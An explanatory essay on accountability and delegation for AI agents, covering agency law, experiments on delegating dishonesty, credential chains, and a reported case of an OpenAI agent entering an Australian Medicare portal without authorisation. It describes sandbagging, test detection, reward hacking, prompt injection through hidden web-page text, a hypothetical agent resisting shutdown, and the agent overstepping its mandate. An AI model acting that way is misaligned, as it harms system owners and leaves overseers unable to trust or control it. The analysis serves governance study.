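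Agency loss has a different cause when the agent is an AI. The manager in Jensen and Meckling's firm departs from the owners' wishes because he gains by it. An AI agent usually has nothing comparable to gain, and the problem more often begins with its instructions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared those instructions to employment contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). No contract covers everything, because people cannot foresee every situation and some conditions cost too much to write down or prove. Shared norms and the courts fill the gaps in contracts between people. Their example is a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in the way, a human worker walks round it, even though the contract doesn't mention it. The robot knocks it over if that is the quickest route and the vase does not affect its reward.

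The principal may also never see the information behind the result. An AI agent that books a hotel might process forty reviews, including one about building work next door, and report only the price. A human travel agent could also fail to mention the building work, but the client could ask him what he knew. Kolt notes that researchers still cannot reliably establish what an AI agent "knows", or whether the agent reports it accurately.

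Training can give a model goals that nobody intended. Developers reward the model for results they can measure, and it may learn to score well in ways that defeat their purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but it also cites controlled experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests or detected that they were being tested. If a model behaves differently during tests, the principal loses much of the best evidence about what it is like.

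Self-interest still affects the relationship, because for-profit companies develop most advanced AI agents. Kolt warns that an AI agent could use a customer's confidential information for personalised marketing or to train other models. That conflict of interest lies with the developer, who can be subject to ordinary penalties.

### Vague goals and dishonest principals

Some principals delegate because they want a result they would be ashamed to produce themselves, although the principal-agent model usually treats the agent as the one who might misbehave. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025).

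In the basic task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others left the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways:

- They wrote rules that fixed which number the machine would report for each roll.
- They chose training data for the machine, from sets of earlier reports that were more or less honest.
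- They set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they wrote rules and only 12 to 16 per cent when they set a goal. Participants who chose training data also cheated more. The pattern was the same whether participants had to delegate or could choose to.

Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has put a lie into words, while someone who moves a dial towards "profit" may get the same result without doing so. The sums were small and the participants were strangers to the experimenters, so the percentages may not apply to a company where an auditor could later read the instructions. The direction of the effect is still a reason to keep a record of those instructions. If a sales director tells an AI agent only to maximise revenue and it misleads customers,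 a forum should ask why the director chose such a loose goal.

In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a large language model. They did not consistently request more cheating from the machines, but the machines were far more likely than people to comply when told to cheat fully. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A human subordinate who refuses or reports an improper order protects the people it would have harmed, but a principal who delegates to software may not face that resistance.

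### What agency law would require

The common law of agency governs relationships in which one person acts on behalf of another and under that person's control, as a lawyer does for a client. Kolt draws on its main American summary, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Under the *Restatement*, only people, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and duties can be agents, so software does not qualify. Kolt uses the law mainly as a source of principles for designing and regulating AI agents.

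**Scope of authority.** An agent must stay within the authority the principal gave and interpret instructions by reasonably inferring what the principal wants. Kolt's test case is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months on a retail website. The user doesn't say which site to use, which customers to approach or how to advertise. A reasonable human agent would infer that fraud is not allowed, and would ask before doing anything drastic. Some researchers try to build AI agents that remain uncertain about the user's goals and therefore ask more often. But each question takes the user's time, and a user who faces fifty of them may start approving everything without reading it.

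The duty of disclosure requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that matter to the task, including the agent's own breaches. An AI agent can automatically produce a detailed log, which few human agents do. But its explanation of an action may not give the real reasons for it, so the principal also needs the log.

The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit. The agent may not profit secretly from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse confidential information. Loyalty becomes difficult when one company supplies both the buyer's AI agent and the seller's. As one remedy, Kolt discusses presuming that an AI agent is disloyal unless it can show how its actions serve the user.

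Even perfect loyalty to the user would not protect other people, since a loyal AI agent would also serve a fraudster well. Kolt therefore argues that AI agents should also consider the interests of people other than the user, but he leaves open whose interests should count and who should settle conflicts between them. Forensic accountability matters more than agent accountability for a bank's customers or a benefits claimant, because they never instructed the AI agent.

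Kolt finds that the law's usual means of enforcing these duties work poorly on software. Incentives address an agent's motives, but an AI agent often fails through incompetence, such as when it faces a situation unlike anything in its training data. Monitoring is expensive when an AI agent works faster than people can read, and relying on people to check a system makes little sense when the buyer chose it because it outperforms people. A second AI agent could monitor the first at the same speed, but it may have the same faults. If its presence leads people to trust the system more, a failure could also do more damage.

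### What takes the place of a penalty

The compliance condition compares the gain from misuse with the expected sanction. A deployed AI agent makes this comparison only if its training has led it to value what the sanction takes away. Developers could try to instill such values, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an AI agent that cared about its own money would have the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. An agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being turned off.

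People can respond to a misbehaving AI agent in other ways:

| Response | Who can usually do it | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developer | How the model behaves, in every copy that receives the update | It takes time, and the fault may survive or reappear in another form |
| Narrower permissions | The user, the deployer or the service it connects to | What the AI agent can reach, whatever its goals | They also block useful work, and it can misuse what remains |
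| Shutdown | Whoever controls its computers or credentials | It stops further action | It repairs nothing, and can be costly if others depend on the system |

Deleting an AI agent, retraining it or narrowing its permissions does not deter misconduct in the way a fine does. An official who reads that a colleague lost her job may behave better the next day, but deleting one copy of a model does not change the other copies. Retraining comes closest to punishment because developers can penalise bad results during it, but it alters the model rather than deterring it. Narrowing permissions depends least on understanding why the agent misbehaved, so it is the best immediate response when nobody yet knows the cause.

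In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argue that software can be accountable without being responsible. They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules that govern those changes. If its actions can cause good or harm, they call it a moral agent, whether or not it has a mind. They compare such systems to search-and-rescue dogs, which people can recognise as the source of a good act without thinking the dogs have duties.

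This view encourages investigators to examine and repair the system even when they cannot find a person to blame. It also carries the risk Nissenbaum described, that people will blame the computer and stop looking for who was responsible. A developer that repairs its model must still give the explanation that Bovens's definition requires.

### A delegation chain, step by step

Because penalties have so little effect on software, most current proposals limit what an AI agent can do and record whom it acts for. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want anyone who deals with an AI agent to be able to verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions its actions require. A website can verify none of this if the agent logs in with its user's password.

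Consider a woman who asks one AI agent to arrange a holiday. It engages another that specialises in flights. Under the kind of scheme these proposals describe, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. The woman proves who she is to an identity service that the airline trusts.
2. She signs a digital credential for the holiday agent. The credential names them both and allows it to spend up to £900 on travel, at listed websites, until Friday.
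3. The holiday agent issues the flight agent a narrower credential, for one flight costing up to £400, which expires in an hour. It cannot pass on more than it holds.
4. The flight agent presents both credentials to the airline. The airline's software follows the signatures back to the woman and checks the purchase against every limit.
5. An intermediary that holds her card details pays, so neither AI agent ever has the card number.
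6. The airline and the intermediary record the purchase together with the whole chain.
7. If she changes her mind before the purchase, she revokes the holiday agent's credential, and the flight agent's credential stops working too.

Engineers call the narrowing in step 3 attenuation. Tomašev and colleagues argue for it because it limits the damage an attacker can do by taking over the flight agent. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the separation in step 5, with intermediaries that check each request and carry it out themselves. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes permission from ownership. In its example, Alice lets an AI agent trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times. The permission lapses when that period ends, while a separate record identifies Alice as the agent's accountable owner.

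Agency law has an older version of the same rules. Kolt explains that an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. A credential could settle this by stating whether its holder may delegate further.

A forum can use the name at the top of the chain to decide whom to ask, but not to establish who was at fault. If an office put a junior officer's name on every credential while managers chose the AI agent and its goals, it would recreate Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for failures they had little control over.

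### How a valid chain can still go wrong

Limiting each credential does not necessarily limit total spending. If the holiday agent authorises two other AI agents to spend £500 each, both amounts are below its own £900 limit, but together the two agents can spend £1,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves each sum against the overall limit before any payment goes through. This requires a shared, up-to-date record of what the whole chain of agents has spent.

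The purpose of a task can also get lost as it passes between agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. The woman might ask for a flight with enough time between connections for her father, who uses a wheelchair, but the holiday agent passes on only "cheapest flight under £400". The flight agent then uses valid credentials to book a connection too short for him to make. If each handover preserves such a condition 95 per cent of the time, five handovers preserve it only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

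Someone earlier in a chain of delegation may become untrustworthy, perhaps because a thief has taken over their account, while the credentials further down have not expired. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes that such an event should restrict later requests that depend on that person. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks an AI agent into misusing valid credentials, for example with instructions hidden on a web page.

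Tomašev and colleagues describe how liability is supposed to pass back along a chain in which A engages B and B engages C. If C's mistake harms A, B is still liable to A under their agreement and can seek recourse from C. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that whoever accepts a task should deposit money beforehand and lose it if the work fails. When software accepts the task, the money belongs to the person or company that runs it. The deposit works by deterring that owner, so it is useful only if the owner can be identified from the chain.

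### What exists and what is still a proposal

Permissions that cover a single step are routine. For example, a common standard called OAuth 2.0 lets a calendar app read someone's appointments without learning their password. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, concludes that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but not a chain of steps, and that no deployed standard verifies longer chains. It cites industry figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat AI agents as having separate identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys. If five agents share one key, nobody can tell from a log which of them acted.

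Several companies have published schemes for purchases made by AI agents. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have standardised how agents check out, and Visa's protocol lets merchants authenticate agents. Limits on payments are easy to express as numbers. These schemes would help less with a mandate such as "stop payments only without a reasonable excuse".

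The research on longer chains consists mostly of designs. South and colleagues propose extending OAuth, and Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework that covers everything from permissions to disputes. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes treating each delegation as a contractual relation that software checks continuously while the AI agent runs. It notes that controlling which resources an AI agent can reach is easier than controlling everything it might do. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviewed research on running AI coding agents safely and found only two papers on identity and delegated credentials. One of them proves that a single unverifiable AI agent in a chain undermines verification of every agent after it, but the proof does not show how often real chains fail.

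*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds broad agreement that a delegation chain should preserve its history, narrow authority at each step, tie that authority to a task and produce evidence for auditors, though it describes this agreement as a shared intuition among a few early sources rather than a settled consensus. Otsuka and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if a chain met all these conditions, which is that a credential verifying what an AI agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

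### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files as well as public data. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of its public ones, and had asked it to research medical spending.

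The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI told Information Age that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The incident matters more as a test of how quickly a forum learns that an AI agent has exceeded its mandate.

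In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, following a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct the sequence:

- 19 June: the AI agent entered the portal early in the morning, Australian time. It was still 18 June in California, which probably explains why other reports give that date.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a review of past activity.
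- 10 September: OpenAI emailed a public address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tip-offs.
- 11 September: the agency's security staff saw the email.
- 15 September: they confirmed the vulnerability, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline.
- 19 September: the offices of the prime minister and several other ministers learned of the incident.

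Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he was "deeply disappointed" by the company's delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the access.

The three delays had different causes. For the first 54 days, OpenAI had apparently not noticed what its AI agent had done. For at least the next 29 days, it knew but did not tell the government. The government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay and a duty to report would shorten the second, but neither would shorten the third, which occurred within the government.

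Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he apologised, and that the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that, when asked why the company had not contacted ministers, he said staff had seen the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts. He accepted that this was a mistake.

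He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The forum therefore first learned of the incident from the company, which also supplied most of what it learned afterwards. OpenAI said that it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents with the help of its own AI models, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Few parliaments could repeat that search. A model that helps to look for misconduct may also overlook the kinds it is prone to itself.

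The hearing met most of Bovens's definition of accountability. OpenAI explained itself, members questioned it, and the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". This was forensic accountability, since Australia had delegated nothing to OpenAI. The obligation to come forward and the consequences were weak. The government was still considering mandatory reporting of such incidents and examining whether the breach had violated Australian law. OpenAI suffered embarrassment and the cost of its review, which may be substantial, but no forum had yet penalized it.

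OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and to review its tests going back to November 2025. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during training and testing. As evidence, he cited a later hack involving the New South Wales government, which OpenAI reported within 48 hours. This one quick report suggests that the new procedure can work, but OpenAI made it while under intense scrutiny.

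In September, Marles described the AI agent's contact with three other Australian websites as entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which AI agents took unintended actions.

The documents released in November show that the government was a forum with its own interest in the case. Services Australia's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have wanted to fix the portal before attackers heard about it. But the agency's defences had failed and OpenAI's AI agent had got past them, so both had reasons to delay publicity. The public learned those details because a senator who had no part in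 handling the incident asked for the documents.

### Who should watch the developers

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers accept embedded evaluators from outside organisations, who would work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to this and that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

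These forums differ in what they can find out, whom they depend on and what they can do about misconduct:

| Forum | Information | Independence | Power to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially the most, including tests in progress and conversations with staff | They need the company's permission to stay, and may come to share its outlook | None of their own, unless they may publish or alert a regulator |
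| Outside auditors | Whatever records and systems the company opens to them | They belong to another organisation, but the company may choose and pay them | An adverse report |
| Board committee | Internal reports, mostly from managers | It belongs to the company | It may be able to discipline managers or stop a project |
| Regulator with a reporting law | Whatever the law obliges companies to report | Separate from the company, though ministers may want its investment | Fines or bans, if the law provides them |
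| Parliamentary committee | Testimony and documents | Separate from the company, but its members have party interests | Publicity, and support for new laws |

Auditors need access as much as independence. Kolt supports proposals to give them a model's code and training data, since outsiders who can only query a finished model may miss its faults. Even that access would not have been enough in the Medicare incident, because the evidence was in the records of what the model did during an evaluation. OpenAI's review covered billions of evaluation and training runs.

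An embedded evaluator with the right to search those records might have found the breach before August, although OpenAI's own staff did not. The case for an evaluator is stronger in the following month, when the company had already recorded the incident. An evaluator who saw that record and was free to tell Services Australia could have cut the 29-day delay to one or two days. One bound by a confidentiality agreement could only have urged the company to write sooner. An annual auditor would probably have arrived too late, but could have discovered on an earlier visit that OpenAI had no adequate procedure for notifying governments.

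The accord sets up several of these forums but no legal penalty for ignoring them. A company that breaks its promise risks its reputation, and perhaps stricter laws later. That risk may be enough for a company that depends on public trust, but it is least reliable when a report would be most damaging, because the company then has the most to gain from silence. A reporting law with penalties would make silence riskier, and OpenAI told the Australian committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting. Such a law can penalise only silence that somebody discovers, so it would work best alongside evaluators whom the company cannot dismiss for speaking to the regulator.
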